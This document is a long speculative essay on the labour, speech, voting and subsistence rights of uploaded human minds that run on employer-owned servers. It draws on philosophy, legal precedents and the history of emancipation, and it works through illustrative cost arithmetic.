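A human accountant who resigns can walk out of the building, but Ruth needs her employer to release her file. Suppose another firm offers her $14 a year and she expects to stay for ten years. She would gain $20 in total by moving, so her employer could charge her almost that much for the release. It might also learn of the offer before she mentioned it, since the letter arrived on its server. Even after she left, it could secretly keep a copy of her working.

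A strike is partly a contest over who can go longer without income. If Ruth has saved 10 cents, she can run at human speed for less than four days. Company housing put human strikers under similar pressure. When thousands of Colorado coal miners went on strike in 1913, they had to leave their company houses, and many spent the winter in tents. An upload has no such fallback unless somebody else will run her.

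Uploads do have one advantage, since they can strike while paused. If storage costs a cent a year, Ruth's 10 cents would keep her file for ten years. A union could therefore strike very cheaply by pausing most of its members and running a few negotiators. But it would have to keep them all on machines that don't belong to the employer. Otherwise the employer would decide when the paused strikers woke up and could slow the negotiators down.

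A strike, however long, achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers. American law lets employers hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay, but finding and training humans takes time. If one digital accountant agreed to be copied, an employer could replace a thousand striking accountants in an afternoon. This would weaken strikes wherever the law allowed unlimited copying, even if the strikers owned their hardware.

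### Speech and privacy on a private server

Everything Ruth reads or writes passes through her host's machines. The host could block a pamphlet, delay it until after an election, or change a few words. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so an American host could usually do this without violating the Constitution.

The best precedent for Ruth is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile with homes, shops and a post office. It also paid the deputy sheriff who policed the town. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature near the post office and refused to leave, so the deputy arrested her. Alabama argued that the company could control people in its town much as a homeowner controls guests.

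The justices overturned Marsh's conviction. Hugo Black wrote for the majority that ownership "does not always mean absolute dominion", and that an owner who opens property to the public has to respect more of the public's rights. He added that people in company towns were free citizens who needed uncensored information. Many people lived in such towns; in the early 1920s, about half of American soft-coal miners lived in company houses, including almost 80 per cent of those in West Virginia.

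Ruth could argue that a server where thousands of uploads live, shop and meet is a town too. But the majority relied on Chickasaw being open to everyone, and it accepted that the company could have closed the town to the public, which a host could do with a firewall. The company also needed the state's help to remove Marsh, and the ruling stopped the state from punishing her, whereas a host can delete a message without the state's help. Later judges have also kept the precedent narrow. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that it didn't cover a shopping centre, and in 2020 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to YouTube. A place where people live is closer to Chickasaw than either of those, so Ruth might still win, but a statute written for hosts would serve her better.

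Privacy is harder to protect than speech. Even if nobody can read a thought from a saved state, the host can start a copy of Ruth, ask the copy what she thinks of management, and then delete her. The copying and the deletion would both be illegal, but if Ruth suspects this happens, she may avoid even thinking about joining a union.

### Getting to court

Filing a civil case in an American federal court costs $405, enough to run Ruth for more than 40 years. The $300 that a human lawyer might charge for an hour would run her for another 30. These obstacles might shrink, since courts can waive fees for poor people, and a digital lawyer who earned $12 a year for 2,000 hours of work would cost less than a cent an hour.

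Time is a bigger problem. If Ruth's employer dismisses her when she sues and the case takes two years, she needs $20 to keep running until the verdict. She could pause while her lawyer carried on, but then she couldn't answer questions or decide whether to settle. Running slowly would save money but leave her little time to meet the court's deadlines. By contrast, an upload whose employer runs her at a thousand times human speed would spend almost three years in the conditions she complained about if a judge took one day to grant an emergency order.

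### What is wrong with a kind host?

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Ruth is not free even if her host has never read a message, blocked a pamphlet or refused to release a file. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with your choices whenever they like. One of his later examples is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, indulges her in almost everything, but law and custom let him stop, so she can do as she likes only while he allows it.

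Pettit suggests an "eyeball test", by which people are free enough if they can look others in the eye without fear or deference. Ruth would probably fail it. If the company could stop running her tomorrow, she has good reason to laugh at her manager's jokes, even if the manager would be horrified to learn that she laughs out of fear.

Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary jobs in *Private Government* (2017). She thinks a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private if those in charge can treat how they govern as none of the governed people's business. By this definition, most American workplaces are private governments, because employees have little say in the rules and can lose their jobs for almost any reason. Ruth's employer governs far more of her life. She never leaves its premises, and it controls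 her home, her post and how fast she thinks. Anderson would object that Ruth has no say in how her employer uses those powers, even if her manager is kind.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects to Pettit's view with the example of a gentle giant. The giant is strong enough to rule a nearby village, but he lives in a cave and wants nothing to do with anyone. Pettit's view seems to imply that the villagers are unfree, which Kramer finds hard to believe. He thinks their freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere. A host could similarly say that Ruth loses almost nothing if the host is almost certain to leave her alone.

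Kramer's point is fair for a short stay with a reliable host. But companies get new managers, go bankrupt and sell their servers, and an upload may live for a very long time. If a kind host has a 2 per cent chance each year of passing to an unkind owner, the chance of this happening within a century is about 87 per cent. So even someone who cares only about probabilities would want some limit on the host's power.

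### Would competition protect workers?

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more power over a worker than a shopper has over a grocer. Telling an employee to type a letter instead of filing a document is like asking the grocer for tuna instead of bread, and either side can stop dealing with the other. On this view, a host that read its workers' messages would lose those workers to a host that didn't.

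Freedom of contract would also let Ruth decide how much protection to buy. If encrypted storage costs 2 cents a year and she would rather have the 2 cents, a law that makes her buy the storage leaves her worse off. This is a serious objection to regulation when workers keep only a few cents of their wages. Tyler Cowen argues, in a reply printed in Anderson's book, that workers often benefit when employers restrict what their colleagues may say. Ruth might well prefer a host that removes people who harass her.

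Anderson compares the argument that workers can always quit to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. But leaving a country is far harder than changing grocers, and that difficulty matters. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that easy exit is itself a remedy for domination, because a boss has little power over workers who can easily quit.

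Hosts may compete hard for Ruth before she signs a contract, but afterwards one of them has her file and she can't easily leave. She also can't tell whether that host is keeping its promises, because she can't see who has read her memory. Competition is therefore a better argument for forcing hosts to release files than for leaving hosts unregulated. If files were easy to move and outsiders could inspect the hosts, Ruth would need fewer detailed rules about messages and working conditions.

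### Free people on an employer's land

The end of slavery gave many people new legal rights while they still lived on their former owners' land. Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 paid owners in its Caribbean colonies and elsewhere £20 million in compensation. As Cazzola explains, it also made most of the people it freed serve as "apprentices", who had to work 45 hours a week for their former owners in return for food, clothing and shelter (their running cost, in Ruth's terms). They earned wages only for extra hours.

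Apprentices had the right to complain to special magistrates, who visited the plantations. Just over a hundred magistrates served more than 600,000 freed people, or about one for every 6,000. Planters dominated many of the local assemblies that filled in the details of the law. In Jamaica, Barbados and St Vincent, the assemblies let planters demand continuous work in an undefined "emergency". One magistrate complained that most colonial assemblies were treating the imperial Act as "waste paper".

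Apprenticeship ended in 1838, but many workers still lived in houses the estates owned. On Barbados, according to openDemocracy, planters often evicted them over trivial matters that seemed to threaten the planters' authority. They evicted Betsy Cleaver while she was heavily pregnant and had two young children. The campaigner Samuel Prescod called workers in this position only "nominally free". Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Planters vs workers in post-emancipation Tobago* describes tenants who knew they could lose their homes at any time.

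Some states in the American South passed Black Codes that required freed people to sign labour contracts with white planters. Searchable Museum's *Visions of Freedom* notes that even being out of work became a crime. Many freed people thought the solution was to own land. W. W. Norton's *The Meaning of Freedom* quotes Merrimon Howard, a Mississippi freedman, who wrote that only land would let poor people enjoy "the sweet boon of freedom". Svabek (2022) finds in *Grounded Freedom* that freed people valued land partly because it gave them privacy and a defence against domination. Ruth would have similar reasons to want her own machine.

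Freed people also changed the terms of their work by disputing them. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and concludes that such disputes won more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments alone would have. This is a good reason to let digital people help write the rules about hosts, though it is doubtful that they could win as much. Caribbean planters feared a shortage of labour, so workers could put pressure on them by holding out for better terms. An employer who could copy its most obedient digital worker would have much less reason to agree to such terms.

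### Losing the vote by needing help

Frederick Douglass said in 1865 that slavery would not be abolished until black men could vote, according to W. W. Norton's *What visions of freedom did the former slaves and slaveholders pursue*. But a dependent person's vote is easy to take away. Until 1918, British people who accepted poor relief, a form of public support, lost their vote. The only important exception, which Parliament made in 1885, was for people who received only medical care, according to Higginbotham's *Poor Relief Disfranchisement*.

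In June 1916 an MP asked whether a soldier whose health had broken down in the army, and who had left without a pension, would lose his vote if he had to ask for relief. The minister's reply in Hansard (1916), the official record of parliamentary debates, was in effect that he would. The UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act* (1918) ended this disqualification, but Hansard (1927) records that the officials who administered relief in Bradford called for its return "in the interests of public probity". In March 1928 MPs debated whether to stop recipients voting for the boards that paid them (Hansard, 1928).

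People on relief were sometimes denied the vote for fear that they would vote themselves more of it. Voters might have the same fear about uploads if the state paid to run those who had lost their jobs. An upload could then lose her vote when she most needed politicians to care whether she kept running.

The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that property qualifications for voting excluded people whose poverty left them with "no will of their own". A landlord or employer could tell such people how to vote. Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872 partly to prevent this. It works because a voter can promise her employer one vote and secretly cast another.

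Ruth couldn't fool a host about her vote if it could read her memory or question a copy of her. The electoral authorities might run her on a neutral machine for the five minutes it takes to vote, at a cost of about a hundredth of a cent. They could also erase her memory of voting before sending her back. But her host could still start a copy the night before and ask whom she meant to support. A secret ballot for uploads would only work if hosts couldn't run them without being detected.

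### One person, one vote

If every copy has a vote, anyone with enough money can buy an election. If running a copy costs $10 a year, running it for one day costs less than 3 cents. If enough machines were available, running 150 million copies, roughly the number of people who vote in an American presidential election, would cost about $4 million for polling day, far less than campaigns already spend.

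A waiting period wouldn't help much. If copies had to exist for a calendar year before voting, their creator could run them at a thousandth of human speed for a cent each, then speed them up for the election. The total would still be under $6 million. The law could instead require a year of experience, which costs $10 per copy at any speed and would raise the total to $1.5 billion. But a copy who works can pay for her own year, so an accounting firm might create a million voters unintentionally, just by hiring.

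Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large majority of digital voters would control taxes, public payments and property law, although humans might depend on all of these. They suggest that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably restrict births or make parents put up money for each child's support. If people could duplicate themselves, we might also require anyone who made copies to share their voting power with the copies. Ruth and 999 copies of her would then have a thousandth of a vote each, and making more copies would not increase their total influence.

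This prevents people from buying elections with copies of themselves, and it seems fair to an original who chooses to be copied, but it is much less fair to the copies. A copy made ten years ago may have her own friends and politics, and a law on deletion affects her as much as anyone, yet she has only a thousandth of a vote because of a choice her original made before she existed. In the example of the babies, a limit on births burdens the parents, but nobody proposes giving a child from a large family a smaller vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing rules for digital minds by asking whether we would accept them for humans in the same position, and this rule looks doubtful by that test.

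The rule must also specify who counts as the copy's maker. If an employer makes a million copies of Ruth, it has no vote to share with them because it is a company. If the law divides Ruth's vote instead, a dishonest host could make 999 copies of her, edit them to support its candidate, and leave her with a thousandth of her vote. Refusing votes to unauthorised copies would prevent this, but it would disenfranchise people who are also victims of the crime.

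It would be fairer to limit copying in advance and give every lawfully made copy a full vote. The state could issue a fixed number of permits each year, so the restriction would fall on people who want to make copies rather than on the copies. But the limit could raise wages, which would make hidden copies more profitable.

Another option is to have two legislative chambers, one elected by humans and one by digital people, and require both to approve new laws. Federations already accept unequal votes. For example, Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people and California about 39 million, but each elects two US senators. Two chambers would protect humans from being outvoted, though someone could still gain control of the digital chamber by making copies of digital people who vote their way.

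### Weakening the host's hold

A right to move would do the most for Ruth. Her host would have to send her complete file, in a format that other hosts could run, within a fixed time and even if she owed money. It would then have to erase its copy and let an inspector check. The law would also need to specify that an employee who takes her own skills with her is not stealing a trade secret. The European Union's Data Act is a partial precedent. Since September 2025 it has required cloud companies to let customers switch to a rival, and from January 2027 they may not charge for the switch.

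Moving a mind could take weeks. At the estimated 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for a human brain, sending one over a connection of ten gigabits a second would take 12 to 24 days. If the old host could stop running Ruth as soon as she gave notice, she would be paused during the transfer. The old host should therefore have to keep running her on the usual terms until the new host has the whole file. She would also need a new host willing to take her, and money of her own to pay for it unless she had some guaranteed income.

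Separating hosts from employers would stop an accounting firm from switching off its own accountants. There is a precedent in American railways, which Congress barred in 1906 from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could refuse wagons to competing mines. But separation alone could make Ruth worse off, since forced labour is harder to prove when one company gives the orders and another deletes the workers. A separate host should therefore have to accept anyone who can pay, keep her messages from her employer, and give her time to find work if she loses her job. The extra company would also raise her running cost.

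Ruth could also encrypt her saved state and keep the key herself. A host or thief with only the encrypted file couldn't run it but could delete it, so she would need a second copy elsewhere. She couldn't enter the key while paused, so a friend, lawyer or public trustee would have to hold a spare. She could split the spare between three people, any two of whom could restart her, to guard against one dying or taking a bribe.

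The key protects her only while she is in storage, because an ordinary processor has to decrypt her to run her. Some processors keep their memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and they allow an outsider to verify which program is running. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around these protections, especially when they have physical access to the hardware, as a host does. Until someone builds processors with protections that the owner can't get around, an upload who wants real privacy will need her own machine or a host that inspectors visit often.

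## How could existence be guaranteed without a wage?

Encryption and the right to change hosts help Ruth only while somebody is paying to run her. If she loses her job and has no savings, somebody else has to pay her $10 a year, and they may well ask why they should.

### Is anyone owed a running cost?

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that subsistence is a right because people can't enjoy any other right without it. Tomalty sets out the steps of his argument in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*. In Shue's sense, people enjoy a right only if society reasonably guarantees it against threats that are common, serious and possible to remedy. If everyone has a right to something, they also have a right to whatever they need to enjoy it. Lacking the means to live threatens every right, so anyone who believes in any human rights has to count subsistence among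 them.

Shue gives two reasons for thinking that poverty threatens every right. The first is that hungry people may be too weak to use their rights. Simon Caney objects that some rights don't require strength, since a starving man can still enjoy his right not to be beaten. Shue's second reason is that desperate people will trade their rights away. Someone without food might agree to limited torture in exchange for a meal.

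Both reasons apply especially strongly to uploads. A paused upload can't do anything, and a host could offer her a month of running if she lets it read her memories. Critics of Shue answer that the law could ban such bargains. Elizabeth Ashford replies that a ban leaves the poor person worse off, because she would have agreed only if the alternative was worse. If the law forbade the host's offer and did nothing else, Ruth would keep her privacy but stay paused.

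Onora O'Neill raises a harder objection, that a right must be a claim against somebody in particular. Everyone can refrain from torturing Ruth, but it isn't clear which of eight billion people owes her $10. Tomalty accepts this objection and concludes that Shue hasn't established a moral right that people hold simply because they are human. But Shue's argument still supports a legal right, because a law can specify who pays.

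Most governments have already accepted a legal right of this kind. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) recognises everyone's right to social security and to an adequate standard of living, including food, clothing and housing. Governments that ratify it undertake to achieve these rights progressively, using the maximum of their available resources, and without discrimination by birth "or other status". An upload could argue that a server is her housing and that being a copy is a status. A court might answer that the covenant covers only humans, since its preamble refers to the "human family". She couldn't rely on the covenant in Utah, because the United States has signed but not ratified it.

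The details of subsistence would need to be adapted for digital people. In *Poverty and Rights*, Nickel quotes Shue's list of what subsistence includes: clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. Ruth instead needs processor time, power and storage, and her nearest equivalent to preventive care is a backup.

#### The libertarian reply

Robert Nozick thought that a right to life doesn't entitle anyone to whatever they need to live, because other people may already own it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that the rights he starts from forbid people to do certain things to you but don't require them to do anything for you. He thinks each person has only one life, and nobody may sacrifice part of it for somebody else's benefit, as taxing a host to run Ruth would. *Nozick’s Libertarian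 Theory of Justice* suggests that he is discussing only duties that others may enforce, so he could still think the host ought to help her out of kindness.

Shue answers that rights against interference cost money too. An article from Oxford University Press cites political rights, which people can't use without police, lawyers and courts. Nozick's own minimal state protects property against theft, and somebody has to pay for that. A right can therefore be expensive and still be a right, but this doesn't quite show that Ruth may have her electricity at another person's expense, since the police also protect the person who pays for them.

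In *Nozick, Libertarianism, and Rights*, Hodson finds a more damaging concession in Nozick's own book. Suppose every water hole in a desert dries up except one. Nozick says its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought wasn't his fault. Hodson concludes that the right to life limits property rights even when the owner has done nothing wrong. He adds that keeping everyone alive normally takes only a small part of what people own, and that they can trade the rest as they please.

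Whether this helps Ruth depends on how her host came to control what she needs. Nozick distinguishes the owner of the last water hole from a medical researcher who invents a cure, because patients who can't afford the cure are no worse off than if he had never invented it. A host that designs and builds its own processors resembles the researcher, while one that has bought up most of the available power looks more like the water hole's owner.

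### A basic income

The simplest guarantee is a basic income, an equal payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Shulman and Bostrom point out that rapid copying of digital people could quickly exhaust it. Suppose a country has ten million humans and $100 billion a year to distribute, so each of them gets $10,000. If a billion digital people join them, each needing $10 a year, everyone gets about $99. That is enough for a digital person, but no human could live on it. After about 3.3 further doublings of the digital population, the payment falls below $10, which is too little to run a digital person either.

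Payments could also vary with need. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* observes that many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people regard this as unfair to the others. A government could similarly pay each digital person $10 and divide the rest among the humans, who need more. The table compares this policy with equal payments.

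| Digital people | Equal payment to everyone | Payment to each human if each digital person gets $10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 billion | $99 | $9,000 |
| 2 billion | $50 | $8,000 |
| 4 billion | $25 | $6,000 |
| 8 billion | $12 | $2,000 |
| 10 billion | just under $10 | nothing |

Paying by need works well at first, when the first billion digital people cost each human only a tenth of their income. But the fund runs out at almost the same point under either policy, and if the digital population doubled every month, as Hanson expects the economy to, it would reach that point in little more than three months. Before then, the government would also face an ugly choice about where its money does the most good, since $10 runs a digital person for a year but supports a human on $10,000 a year for less than nine hours.

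The assumption of a fixed fund is pessimistic, because a growing economy produces more tax. If revenue doubled whenever the population did, everyone would still get $99. But an accountant earning $12 a year could pay almost no tax, so the money would have to come from the owners of land, hardware and other capital. Shulman and Bostrom expect natural resources to become the limit eventually.

A generous payment would also encourage copying, which would shrink the payment. If every digital person received $99 a year, a host could create a copy, refuse to release her file and charge her nearly all of the money, for a profit of up to $89 a year. Hosts would gain by making more copies until the payment fell to about $10, the cost of running each one. This is why Bostrom and Shulman think a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

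### A minimum wage

A minimum wage costs the government little, since employers and their customers pay for it. But it gives nothing to people without jobs, who are the ones in danger of being paused or deleted. It could also leave some people without work, because if software can do the accounts for $4, no one will hire Ruth to do them at a legal minimum of $15.

Evidence from human workers is fairly reassuring. Verkerke (2015) argues that it casts considerable doubt on the claim that American labour regulation dramatically reduces jobs for young people, though most studies suggest that minimum wages modestly reduce them. But digital workers, unlike human ones, can be copied. If the law doubled a digital accountant's hourly pay, investors would want to create more accountants, and an employer could split each job between two of them. Each would work half the hours for about the same $12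 a year as before. Alex Tabarrok similarly argues on Marginal Revolution that tips don't affect Uber drivers' take-home pay because new drivers can join so easily.

A minimum wage could still stop short-lived copies, who never sleep or rest, from undercutting everyone else. It would need to be about a third of a cent an hour, or three times the hourly running cost. An accountant who worked eight hours a day would then earn the full $10 she needs to run for a year. The United Nations covenant supports such a rule, because it recognises rights to rest, leisure and pay that provides a decent living.

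The minimum would have to come with a guaranteed number of hours, or employers could divide up the jobs as before. A high minimum would also make hidden copies more profitable.

### Money set aside before creation

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a bond for parents who could make babies every few minutes, and the same bond would work for copies. At 5 per cent interest after inflation, an endowment of $200 pays $10 a year permanently, however many other copies exist. The creator would owe the money, which also resolves O'Neill's question about who owes it. Even Nozick's followers should find this easier to accept than a tax, because the person paying chose to create someone who would need the money.

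It would be difficult to find anyone to pay for guaranteed existence. A lender who creates a digital accountant normally expects her to work because she needs money to continue existing, but with $200 in the bank she could live forever without working.

Some people would pay without expecting a profit. A dying woman could endow her own upload, and an original with $100,000 could endow 500 copies. Investors might pay too, if enough copies chose to work. Suppose an investor wants $10 a year on each $200 endowment and $2 a year towards each copy's training. If four in five copies work, each worker has to bring the investor $15 a year instead of $12, to cover the copies who don't work. Because the workers no longer need wages to live, they will also want some pay for themselves, say $3 a year, which brings the wage to $18.

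Under these assumptions, accountancy costs 50% more than it did at $12, and in return every accountant can afford to quit. That seems a good bargain, although it depends heavily on how many copies choose to work. If only two in five did, the wage would have to be $33. The investor would also need a way to collect the money without forcing anyone to work, such as a contract for five-sixths of whatever a copy earns.

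An endowment can fail after the copy exists. If interest fell to 1 per cent, $200 would bring in only $2 a year, enough to run the copy at a fifth of human speed. The host shouldn't hold the money, since it could take all of it by raising its prices. Requiring an endowment also comes too late for people who are already running without one. Their makers may have disappeared or gone bankrupt, and a hidden copy's maker never posted a bond.

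### Limits on copying

A government could instead issue a fixed number of permits to make copies. This would protect a basic income from dilution and could help pay for one. In the earlier example of a law allowing only 100,000 accountants, each job brought in $470 a year more than it cost. If the government auctioned the permits and collected most of that, it would have up to $47 million a year, enough to run 4.7 million unemployed people at human speed.

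The main objection to limiting reproduction is that people should be free to decide whether to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom accept that such limits would violate reproductive liberty if a government imposed them on humans as we are now. But they argue that we would accept these limits on ourselves if we could multiply as fast as software, since a few people could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system.

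Part of the objection to limits on copying concerns what governments do to people's bodies. China enforced its one-child policy with forced abortions and sterilisations, whereas a limit on copying would only stop someone from loading a file. But the wish for a family doesn't depend on having a body, and an upload might reasonably resent having to ask an official for permission to have one. The objection is weaker for commercial copying. Most of the copies in Hanson's economy exist because an investor expected a profit, and a company has no reproductive liberty to violate. Bostrom and Shulman are particularly concerned about companies and states that create minds without any parental feeling for them. A strict limit on commercial copying, with a more generous one for families, would meet much of the objection.

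Even a generous limit on copying would have to restrain population growth. Suppose everyone could make one copy in a lifetime. Each copy would also be a person with the same right, so a billion people could become ten billion after nine rounds of copying, which might take an afternoon. The law would have to make people wait before copying themselves, or let them do it only when somebody else had died.

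Bonds also restrict poor uploads more than rich ones. An upload on a subsistence wage might need most of a century to save for a $200 bond, while a rich one can have a hundred descendants within hours. A lottery for permits would treat them equally, though most entrants would not get one.

### Owning a machine

An endowment can be a machine instead of money. Suppose a machine costs $30 and lasts five years, which comes to the $6 a year assumed earlier, and power and repairs cost another $4 a year. Because the machine wears out, a digital person who owns hers spends about as much in the long run as one who rents, but she is protected against rising rents.

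Owning the machine she runs on could be worth a great deal to an upload. In the earlier example of scarce hardware, competition pushed the yearly rent for a machine up to about $46. An upload living on $10 of interest a year could then afford to run at little more than a fifth of human speed. An upload who owned her machine could keep running at human speed, or run at half speed and rent out the other half of the machine's capacity for about $23 a year.

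She would still have to pay for power, find a safe place for the machine and keep a backup somewhere else in case of fire. Most people on subsistence wages couldn't save $30, so either the state or their makers would have to provide the machine. If the law required makers to give every copy a machine and enough money to maintain it, this would be another form of the endowment, and a safer one when hardware is scarce.

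### Insurance among copies

Copies of the same person could agree to support each other when they lose their jobs. Hanson told io9 that ems would trust these families, which he calls clans, more than other groups, and that clans might negotiate and invest for their members. Nozick could not object to this arrangement, since everyone who pays has agreed to do so.

If five of Ruth's 100 copies are out of work, keeping them running at human speed would cost the other 95 about 53 cents each. That is too much for people who keep only a few cents of their wages. Running the five at a hundredth of human speed would cost the others about half a cent each.

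Copies avoid two problems that make unemployment insurance difficult to sell. Insurers worry that people who expect to lose their jobs will buy the most cover, but the copies all have similar prospects. Insurers also can't easily tell whether someone really can't find work, but Ruth's family could judge this from the experience of dozens of copies with the same skills.

Copies, however, tend to lose their jobs together. If new software replaces accountants and only five of the 100 still have work, those five would have to pay $190 a year each. Ruth's family would do better to join with 19 others of the same size in different trades. If everyone in one trade then lost their jobs, the rest could support them for 53 cents a year each. But a larger pool would include the strangers whom copies joined together to avoid, and software that can replace accountants may soon replace lawyers as well.

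### A floor of storage or slow running

Bostrom and Shulman propose that AI companies should already be saving the final states of their most advanced systems, so that somebody could revive them later. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of a system's running costs on storing it. For Ruth that would be a cent a year. The $100 billion fund could store ten trillion people at that price, or run a trillion at a hundredth of human speed for 10 cents each.

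By these numbers, guaranteeing everyone at least storage or slow running would be by far the cheapest public guarantee. But even that could not be sustained if copying had no limit, because a billion people become a trillion after ten doublings, which could take less than a year in the economy Hanson describes.

Storage also suits the covenant's promise to achieve social rights progressively, because a paused upload can wait until her government is richer, while a starving human can't wait ten years for food. But the government might never restart her and still claim to have respected her right to life. On Shue's argument, this would not be a guarantee, because a person in storage can't enjoy any of her other rights.

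A legal minimum should therefore include some experience each year. Ten cents would pay for a year at a hundredth of human speed, or for about three and a half days at full speed with the rest of the year paused. Ruth might prefer the second, because she could spend those days seeing her daughter, talking to her lawyer and applying for jobs, none of which she could do well at a hundredth of other people's speed.

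### If other countries don't join in

Most of these guarantees raise the cost of digital labour, and an accountant's work is easy to buy from abroad. If one country's endowed accountants charge $18 a year and another's charge $12, many clients will choose the second. Hanson expects places with costly protections to fall behind in this way. Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reproduces his answers to readers on the subject. He predicts that most places will hold commissions and small trials while a few leave ems alone, "perhaps just due to neglect", and that those few will soon dominate the world economy.

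The more the protections slowed growth, the faster countries with lax rules would pull ahead. Suppose a lax country's economy doubles every month and a strict country's doubles every two months because of its rules. After a year, the lax economy has grown about 4,000-fold and the strict one 64-fold. But if the rules reduced the number of doublings by only 1 per cent, the lax country would be just 9 per cent ahead after a year. At growth rates close to today's, the gap would open even more slowly.

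Hanson also told io9 that the rules most likely to survive are those that give a place an advantage, and guaranteeing existence could give a country one. Talented people might agree to be scanned only in countries that promised never to delete them. Such a promise would do more to attract the first uploads than to protect later copies, since investors need only a few willing originals.

American states had a similar problem with child labour. Cotton mills in strict states had to compete with mills that employed children, so in 1916 Congress banned the interstate shipment of goods from factories that employed young children. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1918. In 1941 it overruled that decision and upheld a law that set a national minimum wage and restricted child labour. The solution worked because the states had a common legislature, but it took 25 years, and Hanson's economy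 would double 300 times in that period.

Countries have no common legislature, and treaties on social rights are usually weak. More than 170 countries have joined the 1966 covenant, but it mainly requires them to send the United Nations progress reports, in which they may explain why they haven't made more progress. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that Shue's reasoning implies a duty to set up a world government, and that its power to coerce people would undermine other rights Shue's argument supports.

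Shipping offers a more encouraging precedent. Shipowners can register a vessel in almost any country, much as a host could move its workers to almost any server. Under the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, countries that have joined can inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain them for serious mistreatment of their crews, even if the country of registration hasn't joined. This removes much of the advantage of registering in a country with lax rules. Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships, was the first country to ratify the convention.

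By the same method, a country could ban the sale of tax returns prepared by digital accountants who lack endowments. Enforcing this would be harder than inspecting ships, because a tax return can cross a border while the server running the accountants stays abroad. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rival countries might jointly build an AI to enforce their agreements, as long as each could check that the other hadn't hidden a loophole in it. For many purposes the AI would need at least human-level ability, so it might have its own claim to a guaranteed existence.

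### Whom each arrangement protects

| Arrangement | Who pays | People already running | Copies made later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Yes, until there are too many copies | Yes, until there are too many copies |
| Minimum wage | Employers and customers | Only those with jobs | Only those with jobs |
| Endowment before creation | Whoever makes the copy | No | Yes, if the investment lasts and rents stay low |
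| Limits on copying | People who want to make copies | Indirectly, by protecting wages and public funds | Indirectly, if they have permits |
| Owning a machine | The owner, her maker or the state | Only those who can get one | Only if the maker has to provide one |
| Insurance among copies | The members | Members, unless they all lose work together | Only if a family admits them |
| Storage or slow running | Taxpayers or hosts | Yes | Yes, until numbers grow about a thousandfold |

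Combining the public minimum with a small endowment would protect both groups without a quota. If makers had to set aside $2 for every new copy, the interest would pay for that copy's minimum, so making more copies couldn't exhaust the public fund. The government would pay only for people who were already running, which for a billion people would cost $100 million a year, or a thousandth of the fund. The $2 would add about 10 cents a year, or less than 1 per cent, to the cost of an accountant who earns $12, so a country could probably afford to require it even if its neighbours didn't. Ruth would still need a job to live at the same speed as her daughter, but she would continue to exist if she lost it.
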